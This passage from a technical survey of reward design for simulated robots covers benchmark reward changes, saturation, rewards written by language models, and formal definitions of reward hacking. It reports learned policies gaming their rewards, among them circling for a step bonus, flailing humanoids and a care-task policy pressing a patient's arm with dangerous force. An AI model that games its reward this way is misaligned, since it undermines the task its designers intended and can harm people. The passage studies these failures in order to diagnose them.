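and someone has to choose α. A made-up humanoid shows how much depends on the choice. It can run at 6 metres per second with a squared action of 8, walk at 2 metres per second with a squared action of 1, or stand still with negligible effort. Its rewards per step are:

| α | Run | Walk | Stand |
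|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −18 | −1 | 0 |

Running is best for the humanoid when α is below about 0.57, walking is best from there to 2, and standing still is best above 2. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 doesn't change the best behaviour, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 does, so testing a few values can easily miss where the change happens.

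In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) varied α for a humanoid in Brax, a physics engine. They first trained a policy for 500 million steps with Brax's default of 0.1. They then trained two copies for another 100 million steps each, a "risky" one with α = 0 and a "cautious" one with α = 1. The labels are a little misleading because the formula covers only speed and effort. The "cautious" humanoid saves effort, but nothing in the formula makes it less likely to fall.

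Both copies started from the same running policy, so the experiment tests how α alters an existing gait. Training from scratch might have produced gaits that differed more. The paper also plots the two rewards but doesn't measure the gaits, so its results don't show where one style of movement changes into another.

Rame and colleagues mainly propose a way to postpone choosing α until after training. They averaged the weights of the two networks in different proportions and got working intermediate policies, which did better than a straight line between the two original policies' rewards would predict. A policy trained directly with α = 0.5 did slightly better still, but it needed its own training run, whereas a designer can try many averages and choose one after watching the resulting policies.

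### When the reward changes but the name does not

Meta-World is a collection of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Its developers replaced the original reward functions, now called V1, with a new set called V2, but didn't clearly label the change, so researchers went on comparing V2 scores with V1 scores even though they weren't comparable.

*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes both versions. The V1 designers wrote a reward for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. It guided the gripper to move above the object, descend, close, rise past any walls and move to the goal. They made the other tasks' rewards by deleting the steps that didn't apply. On some tasks, maximising the resulting reward would never produce a policy with a high success rate.

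For V2, the designers wrote 50 mostly separate functions. Each combines conditions that score between 0 and 1, much as the Control Suite's tolerance terms do. If all conditions must hold, the function uses the Hamacher product, which for two terms a and b is

ab/(a + b − ab)

The combined reward for two half-met conditions is 0.33, compared with 0.25 under ordinary multiplication, so it falls less steeply. The designers also tried to avoid rewarding movements that the task didn't need, such as lifting the gripper when there was no wall.

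The reward designers kept adding conditions to a task's reward until PPO could learn it. PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks within 20 million steps. This is the kind of tuning that Knox and colleagues warned about, because it may favour algorithms that resemble PPO.

At least some users noticed the change early. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) explains in an appendix that its results for standard methods differ from Meta-World's original ones because the developers had rewritten many rewards after users reported problems. Other comparisons mixed the versions. McLean and colleagues reran three methods that learn ten tasks at once, using ten random seeds. The table gives success rates in per cent:

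| Method | In an earlier paper's comparison | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

The earlier paper had compared a V1 score for Soft Modularization with V2 scores for the other two, so MOORE appeared to lead it by 17 points. With V2 rewards for both, Soft Modularization is 1.7 points ahead, so the apparent progress came from the new reward.

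The results for 50 tasks are less clear. MOORE's published lead over Soft Modularization was 12 points, but in the main rerun it scored 65.3 to Soft Modularization's 65.8. Another table in *Meta-World+* lists MOORE at 72.0 on those tasks, which would restore about half of the lead. PaCo's 85.4 is also doubtful, since its own paper reported 71.6. This example supports McLean and colleagues' recommendation to rerun older methods instead of copying their scores.

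V2 probably helps because its rewards have similar sizes across tasks. For picking and placing, the V1 reward reached about 1,200 per step, while the V2 reward stops at 10. The methods here use networks that estimate returns for all the tasks at once. If an estimate is 10% too high, the error is 120 on the V1 scale and 1 on the V2 scale. Training commonly squares the errors, so the first counts 14,400 times as much as the second, and training does little to correct errors on tasks with small rewards.

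Researchers could compare Meta-World's V1 and V2 rewards only because the benchmark measures success separately from reward. In Gym and the Control Suite, the published score is the reward itself, so a new reward formula would change both what agents learn and how they are scored.

McLean and colleagues now offer both versions as labelled options. Gymnasium puts a version number in each task's name, so readers can also track changes to the body, such as the corrected foot friction in version 5 of Walker2d. But not everyone upgrades. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) still used version 4 in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They also took other algorithms' scores from the original papers where they could, and those comparisons are valid only if every paper used the same version.

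### Tasks with little left to gain

Their algorithm, SimbaV2, is a version of SAC with a network designed to keep training stable. They divided 28 Control Suite tasks into 21 easy ones and seven hard ones, which use the humanoid and the dog. These are average scores after a million steps:

| Algorithm | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 327 | 33 |
| SAC | 762 | 136 |
| TD-MPC2 | 889 | 465 |
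| BRO | 861 | 693 |
| Simba | 864 | 706 |
| MR.Q | 868 | 723 |
| SimbaV2 | 874 | 729 |

On the easy tasks, the best five algorithms are within 28 points of each other, and their margins of error are about that large or larger. TD-MPC2 scores highest on these tasks but is more than 200 points behind the other four on the hard tasks. An average over the easy tasks can no longer rank the leading algorithms, although it still separates them from PPO and SAC.

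SimbaV2 scores 976 out of 1,000 on the Walker walking task. The missing 24 points equal 24 steps without reward, or 0.6 seconds, which is about how long the walker needs to get up from a random starting pose. A better algorithm would add almost nothing to the score, and the same is true of a better gait, since the reward ignores the legs.

A task can also saturate well below a score of 1,000. Lee and colleagues trained SimbaV2 with one, two, four and eight learning updates per step, and its scores on the cart-pole swing-up were 881, 880, 880 and 881. Swinging the pole up takes time, so this is probably close to the best possible score. D4PG reached 846 on the same task in 2018, but it needed 100 million steps. Saturated tasks can still be useful for comparing how quickly algorithms learn.

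A plateau doesn't prove that scores have reached their limit, however. D4PG's score of 531 on the acrobot looked close to the limit in 2018, but TD-MPC2 has since averaged 584. SimbaV2 scores between 802 and 821 on the walker's run task however many updates it gets. If the walker keeps good posture throughout, it is moving at about 6.2 metres per second, below the target of 8. The body may be unable to run faster, or the algorithm may keep finding the same local optimum.

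### What the hard tasks still measure

The hard tasks are not all hard any more. With two updates per step, which is its default, and with eight, SimbaV2 scored:

| Task | Two updates | Eight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, stand | 981 | 972 |
| Dog, walk | 935 | 949 |
| Dog, trot | 861 | 898 |
| Dog, run | 562 | 555 |
| Humanoid, stand | 916 | 933 |
| Humanoid, walk | 651 | 819 |
| Humanoid, run | 194 | 253 |

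A humanoid that stands still already scores 133 to 167 on the running task, so SimbaV2's score of 194 shows less progress than it seems to. If its humanoid stayed upright for the whole episode, it averaged only 0.3 to 0.9 metres per second, depending on its effort. It might instead have moved faster and spent part of the episode on the floor. Either way, algorithms still have a lot of room to improve on this task.

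Taking away direct measurements of the body can make a saturated task difficult again. In *V-Simba*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained agents from camera images on 29 tasks from the Control Suite, Meta-World and Adroit, a set of tasks for a robot hand. In a close comparison on the dog's stand task, their agent learned much faster than an older method, DrQ-v2. Agents that can read their joint angles have nearly solved standing, but the task can still separate methods that learn from images. The reward is no more specific than before, so harder observations don't help it distinguish one posture or gait from another.

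Saturation also affects averages over several benchmarks. Lee and colleagues report an average score of 0.892 for SimbaV2 over 57 tasks, up from 0.780 for its predecessor, Simba. The 21 easy Control Suite tasks make up 37% of the tasks but contribute only about 3% of the improvement. Five Gym tasks contribute nearly 40%, partly because their scores have no upper limit.

Those Gym scores are divided by TD3's, which creates another problem. TD3 averaged 5,165 on Gym's Humanoid, where standing still earns about 5,000. SimbaV2 averaged 10,546, about twice as much. If both humanoids stayed up for the whole episode, SimbaV2's earned about 5,500 points beyond the survival bonus and TD3's only 165, so the ratio of two is a poor measure of how much better SimbaV2's moved.

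### Measures beside return

Success rate is the most common alternative among these studies. McLean and colleagues use it for every Meta-World task, and Lee and colleagues use it for MyoSuite, a benchmark with simulated muscles. It is easier to interpret than return, but it saturates too. With its default settings, SimbaV2 succeeded every time on five of the ten MyoSuite tasks and never succeeded on another, so success rate could show a small improvement or decline on only the remaining four.

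When algorithms earn similar returns, model size and training time can help in choosing between them. Kim and colleagues report that V-Simba has 5.0 million adjustable weights, compared with 7.2 million for DrQ-v2, and takes 4.8 hours rather than 5.4 to train for a million Control Suite steps. These figures don't measure the movement an algorithm produces.

Seyde and colleagues come closer to measuring movement. Besides return, they report how often each motor uses each level of force, and how much of its score a policy keeps when its sensors fail. The force measurements would reveal a policy that constantly switches between extremes. They argue that return alone isn't enough to compare algorithms, because agents may exploit peculiarities of the task or the simulator.

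They also cite energy and maintenance as reasons to avoid bang-bang control on real robots, but they measure neither. The squared action in many rewards is only a rough substitute for energy. A motor holding a crouch produces torque and heat without doing any mechanical work, while a fast-moving joint can do a lot of work with little torque. Each joint's mechanical power is its torque times its speed, and both values are available in a simulator at every step.

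## Rewards tuned by hand and written by language models, from 2023

Designers seldom get a reward right the first time. They write a formula, train a policy, watch what it does, change a term or a weight, and train again. Researchers sometimes call this "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) linked tuning rewards by trial and error to two kinds of misdesign. The first is an invalid task specification, where the behaviour with the highest return isn't the one the designer wants. The second is overfitting, where a designer adjusts the reward until one learning algorithm succeeds, and the result may work badly with others.

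*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) states the design problem in a way that makes this dependence visible:

best reward = the R that maximises the average of F(A(R))

Here A is the whole learning procedure, which turns a reward R into a trained policy, and F is the designer's score for that policy. Changing A can change the best R, even if the designer wants the same behaviour. For example, the survival bonus hindered Mania and colleagues' random search but helped Reda and colleagues' TD3.

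A strong learning algorithm can also hide the differences between rewards. BIRD, a benchmark for comparing methods of reward design, uses a basic version of PPO on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks because a stronger algorithm solves several of them with almost any reasonable reward.

### How a language model writes a reward

Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, hands the trial and error to a language model. It works in rounds:

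1. The language model reads a description of the task and the environment's source code, without the reward that people wrote for it.
2. It writes a batch of reward functions as short Python programs.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy with each reward.
4. The system scores every policy on the task and keeps the reward that produced the best one.
5. The model receives a summary of how each term of that reward changed during training, and uses it to write the next batch.

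BIRD ran its own version of Eureka on a task where a robot arm presses a button. In one round, the language model wrote eight rewards, and all eight passed the checks for coding errors. After a million training steps with each, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded. Error checks can't detect this difference, which is why Eureka uses the extra compute to train a policy with each reward.

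Rewards from Eureka and similar systems often outperform rewards that people wrote, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, but the meaning of this result depends on how the policies are scored. Meta-World has a yes-or-no test of success, such as whether the arm pressed a button, that is separate from any reward. Gym's HalfCheetah and Hopper have no such test, so the paper's version of Eureka ranked candidate rewards by the return that policies trained on them earned under Gym's own reward. A new reward that beats Gym's on this measure is easier to learn from, but the result can't show that it describes running any better, because Gym's reward is the standard for the comparison.

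The team also used EPIC to measure the distance between the new rewards and the hand-written ones. EPIC ignores potential-based shaping and is 0 when two rewards lead to the same best policies. On Meta-World, Eureka's rewards were about 0.2 away from the originals, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Further rounds did not bring the rewards closer; across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. Closeness to the hand-written reward was almost unrelated to the policies' scores, so a search can improve the policy without rediscovering the original formula.

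With a budget of 16 rewards, having the model write them over several rounds with feedback helped on only three of the ten Meta-World tasks. On the other seven, the results were about the same as when it wrote all 16 at once. The team suspects that later rounds mostly adjust the weights of the terms summed in the reward and rarely change its structure. They also tested 30 design choices, some from earlier systems and some their own, and only four clearly helped. One was to keep the policy from the point in training when its return under the reward it was trained on was highest.

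### Walking in circles again

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested model-written rewards mostly in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In one, an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Agents trained only on the sparse reward for reaching the goal succeeded in 2.3% of their final episodes. Agents trained with rewards that the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in a single attempt averaged 58%. The standard deviation between runs was 47 points, close to the largest possible with that average, so in most runs the agent succeeded either almost always or almost never.

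One of the failed rewards added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent went in circles to collect the bonus, as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle did, and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

To separate the effect of the reward from luck in training, Wang and colleagues trained agents with every combination of five model-written rewards and five random seeds. The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation on the key-and-door task, but only 7% on Gym's Hopper. The estimates are rough, and the one for Hopper could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 63%. Still, they suggest that a better reward helps most where some rewards work reliably and others don't.

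The system could also revise a reward after a short trial run, using a program that measured the results and flagged likely faults. With up to three revisions, average success on the key-and-door task rose to 97.6%, compared with 100% for a hand-written reward. Much of this gain may have come from general advice, since success averaged 87.6% when the model received only the measurements and a fixed list of common mistakes, and 68.6% when it received the measurements alone. In a stricter comparison, where the first attempt had the same advice as the revisions, revising had no statistically reliable benefit for any of six combinations of language model and task.

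The warnings gave false alarms on Gym's running tasks. One rule reported reward hacking when the average return was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%. HalfCheetah and Hopper have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero however well the agent ran. The warning appeared every round, and the language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward.

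Wang and colleagues replaced this rule with one that checked whether returns were rising or falling. That stopped the false alarms, but it didn't clearly improve the results:

| Reward used in training | HalfCheetah return | Hopper return |
|---|---|---|
| Gym's own reward | 1,864 | 453 |
| Model-written, first attempt | 2,190 | 485 |
| Model-written, revised after false alarms | 2,040 | 525 |
| Model-written, revised without false alarms | 2,215 | 472 |

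The differences within each column are small compared with the variation between runs. A Hopper trained on Gym's own reward for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 reached 882, so the extra training helped far more than any of the new rewards did.

### Speed multiplied by posture

A model-written reward can also rank finished behaviours correctly and still discourage an agent from learning them. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared systems that turn a written task description into a complete training program, with its own observations, actions, reward and rules for ending an episode. One system was Claude Code, a programming agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. For both the Ant and the Humanoid, its programs ran without errors in nine of ten trials, but none of the resulting policies passed the walking test.

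To pass, a robot had to stay up for 16 seconds, average at least 0.5 metres per second, and stay nearly upright and facing forward after the first second. It had to do this in at least 16 of 20 episodes.

One of the rewards that Claude Code wrote for the Humanoid was

reward = 3.5 × tanh(v) × U × F + U + 0.8F + 0.5H − penalties

where v is forward speed, U measures how upright the body is, F measures how directly it faces forward and H depends on its height. The function tanh(v) rises from 0 at a standstill towards 1 at high speed. The penalties cover vertical movement, hopping, a low body and ending the episode early.

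Je-Gal and colleagues suggest that multiplying speed by posture may weaken the signal that an agent needs to discover walking. Some illustrative numbers make the problem clear. Suppose that U, F and H run from 0 to 1, and that a beginner lurches forward at 0.5 metres per second, which halves its uprightness and heading scores. Leaving out the penalties and giving everyone full marks for height, the rewards per step are:

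| Behaviour | Speed multiplied by posture | Speed added on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Stands upright, facing forward | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Lurches forward at 0.5 m/s | 1.80 | 3.02 |
| Walks upright at 0.5 m/s | 3.92 | 3.92 |

The lurch's speed reward is 0.40 when it is multiplied by posture and 1.62 when it isn't. With multiplication, the beginner gets more reward by standing still. Walking has the highest reward in both columns, so a designer who compared only standing with proper walking would get the same ranking from both formulas.

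The three posture terms also act as a survival bonus of up to 2.3 per step. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, standing forever earns a discounted return of up to 230, so the reward lost through an early fall far exceeds the explicit penalty of 8 for ending the episode. As in Gym's Humanoid, the agent has a strong incentive to stay balanced before it has learned to move.

The Control Suite's walker has a reward that multiplies speed by posture, and many algorithms solve its walking task, so multiplication alone doesn't make walking impossible to learn. Standing earns one sixth of the maximum reward in that task, but 2.3 of a possible 5.8, or about 40%, in Claude Code's formula. That larger share may matter as much as the multiplication.

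Je-Gal and colleagues did not test the multiplication separately. Their system, ARPG, produced policies that passed in nine of ten trials on the Ant and four of ten on the Humanoid, where its successful reward added speed as a separate term. However, ARPG used a different language model, GPT-5.2, and a different procedure for designing the rest of the task. Under their checklist for judging designs, rewarding forward progress only through such multiplication is also a fault, so a low score is not independent evidence against it. The walking test is better evidence that the policies failed, since it measures only behaviour, but it doesn't show which part of the program caused the failure.

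Another programming agent, Codex, mixed up two meanings of "forward" on the Ant. The observations gave the robot's speed relative to its body, while the reward was supposed to use its speed in a fixed direction in the world, and the design did not specify how to convert one into the other. If the program rewards speed relative to the body, an Ant that has turned 90 degrees can run at 1 metre per second and collect the full reward for speed without moving in the intended direction.

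### High scores for flailing and rocking

A better method for writing rewards will not correct a fault in the score that guides it. The BIRD team examined this on HumanoidBench, a benchmark with a simulated humanoid. The benchmark's walking reward multiplies terms for posture, speed and low effort, with a target speed of 1 metre per second. The team used search systems to generate new rewards for walking and crawling, and trained the policies with an algorithm called FastTD3.

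Two of the researchers rated videos of 67 policies. Nine earned at least 75% of the reference reward, which comes with the benchmark, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Many of the humanoids flailed wildly. The raters didn't know which method had produced each video, but they did know the purpose of the study, and two people can't represent public taste. On HumanoidBench, though, there was little room for disagreement, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

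The researchers then wrote two movements by hand. One humanoid hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned rewards comparable to those of the trained policies. No learning was involved, so these rewards can't be the result of an algorithm getting stuck in a local optimum. The reward function gives high scores to movements that nobody would call walking, although this doesn't show that it scores them higher than a good walk.

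In the Control Suite's walk task, rocking can earn a high score because the speed term never falls below 0. An upright walker that spends half its time moving forward at 1 metre per second and half moving backward at the same speed ends where it started but scores about 583 out of 1,000.

A policy can also earn a high reward while behaving dangerously. On Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks, one policy scored well on the reference reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The same policy scored poorly on a separate reward meant to reflect human preferences.

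Some systems avoid the benchmark score and have a model judge images of the trained robot. This allows the same error as with the robot hand that only appeared to be grasping. Force and speed are hard to judge from images, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving the judge direct measurements when the task depends on them. On high-scoring policies, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, while human ratings differed by about 0.23. If the score is right, the model is least accurate when it is used to choose between good policies during a search. On HumanoidBench, however, the score is itself doubtful, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a judge is accurate.

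### Formal definitions of reward hacking

A proxy reward stands in for the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if one policy can have a higher proxy return than another but a lower true return.

Suppose a designer wants the behaviour that the Control Suite's run task rewards, but trains the walker on speed alone. A walker sliding on its back at 8 metres per second earns twice the proxy return of one running upright at 4. Under the suite's formula, the slider scores 125 and the runner 583. Speed is a hackable proxy because the two rewards rank this pair in opposite orders, whether or not any algorithm ever learns to slide.

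The suite's own reward is hackable if the designer also cares how many legs the walker uses. Suppose two walkers earn the maximum reward for every timestep after they stand up, one on one leg and the other on two. If the walker on two legs takes ten timesteps longer to get up, its return is slightly lower, although the designer prefers it. Whenever a proxy gives equal returns to two behaviours that the designer ranks differently, a small handicap like this can produce a pair that satisfies the definition of hackability.

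Bora (2026) notes in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that unhackable proxies are very restricted. Potential-based shaping is unhackable if every episode starts in the same state. Most rewards that people write are hackable, so calling a reward hackable gives little idea of how much trouble it will cause.

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

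In the walker example, suppose the base policy spends a third of its time lying still, a third standing and a third running upright at 4 metres per second. The suite's run formula gives these states rewards of 0.02, 0.17 and 0.58. Speed has a correlation of 0.97 with this true reward, so it looks like an excellent proxy. The base policy scores about 257 points per episode. If optimising speed produces the slider, the score falls to 125, which counts as reward hacking. The correlation doesn't reveal this problem because the base policy never slides on its back.

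The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about a walker that uses only one leg. If the base policy could barely stand, walking on one leg is probably an improvement even for a designer who wants the walker to use both, so it isn't reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The suite's reward is still hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because it can be higher for the one-legged walker than for a slightly slower two-legged one.

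### Proxies outside the reward

Bora argues that the rule that makes training harder, the tests used to evaluate a robot, and the recorded or hand-made motions it is supposed to follow can all be misdesigned just as a reward can, because they too stand in for what the designer wants. The evidence comes from one simulated humanoid that a single researcher trained in four stages on a laptop. The cases show that these faults can happen but not how common they are.

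Two of the faults were in the reward. When the robot had to stand still, its reward was a Gaussian function of its speed. It still received 85% of the full reward when drifting at 0.2 metres per second, so it crept forward. Adding a penalty of 1.5 times the speed reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. The penalty works because it is significant even at low speeds. At 0.02 metres per second, it reduces the reward by 0.03, while the Gaussian term falls by less than 0.002.

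The other fault involved the waist, which one version of the reward left out. The robot twisted its waist to the limit of 45 degrees and kept it there on every step. Choosing by reward or by falls would have favored this policy over the corrected one, since it earned more reward (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%).

A curriculum makes a task harder as the robot improves by some measure. Bora's robot was learning to lift one leg, and its curriculum raised the target whenever the average error across ten joints was below 0.25 radians. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees), but the average error stayed at 0.06 to 0.07 radians because most joints were close to their targets most of the time. The curriculum therefore raised the target at all seven opportunities, even though the robot kept both feet on the floor.

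If one joint in ten is off by 1.03 radians for 30% of the movement, it adds only 0.03 to the average error. That joint would have to be off by more than 8 radians, which is more than a full turn, to fail the test by itself. Bora proposes using the largest error among the joints that should move, and checking directly that the lifted foot carries no weight.

The file used to restart training contained the policy but not the curriculum's level, so a robot that had practised at up to 1.7 metres per second went back to a limit of 1.0 in the next stage. Training scores from the two stages are not directly comparable because the tasks differed.

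Some evaluation results were wrong even though the policy had not exploited anything. In one test, a sideways push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of the robots, while a push of 2 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50%. All the robots had started together, so each push hit them at the same point in their stride. Testing more robots in the same way would have made the result more precise but no more accurate. When Bora randomised the timing, the weaker push knocked over 3% of walking robots and the stronger one 47%, averaged over four directions.

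Randomness in the policy's actions also distorted the measurement of foot height. During training, the foot appeared to reach 61 to 69% of its target height because random exploration tipped it onto its toe, which raised the point that the program measured. With the randomness switched off, the policy didn't lift the foot at all.

The reference motion for the leg lift respected the limits of every joint, but the robot could not have balanced in the lifted pose because its centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, and none produced a policy that stood on one leg. Leaning the supporting leg by 20 degrees reduced the offset to 2 centimetres. When the corrected motion was fed directly to the joints, the raised foot stayed clear of the floor throughout, even without any contribution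 from the policy.
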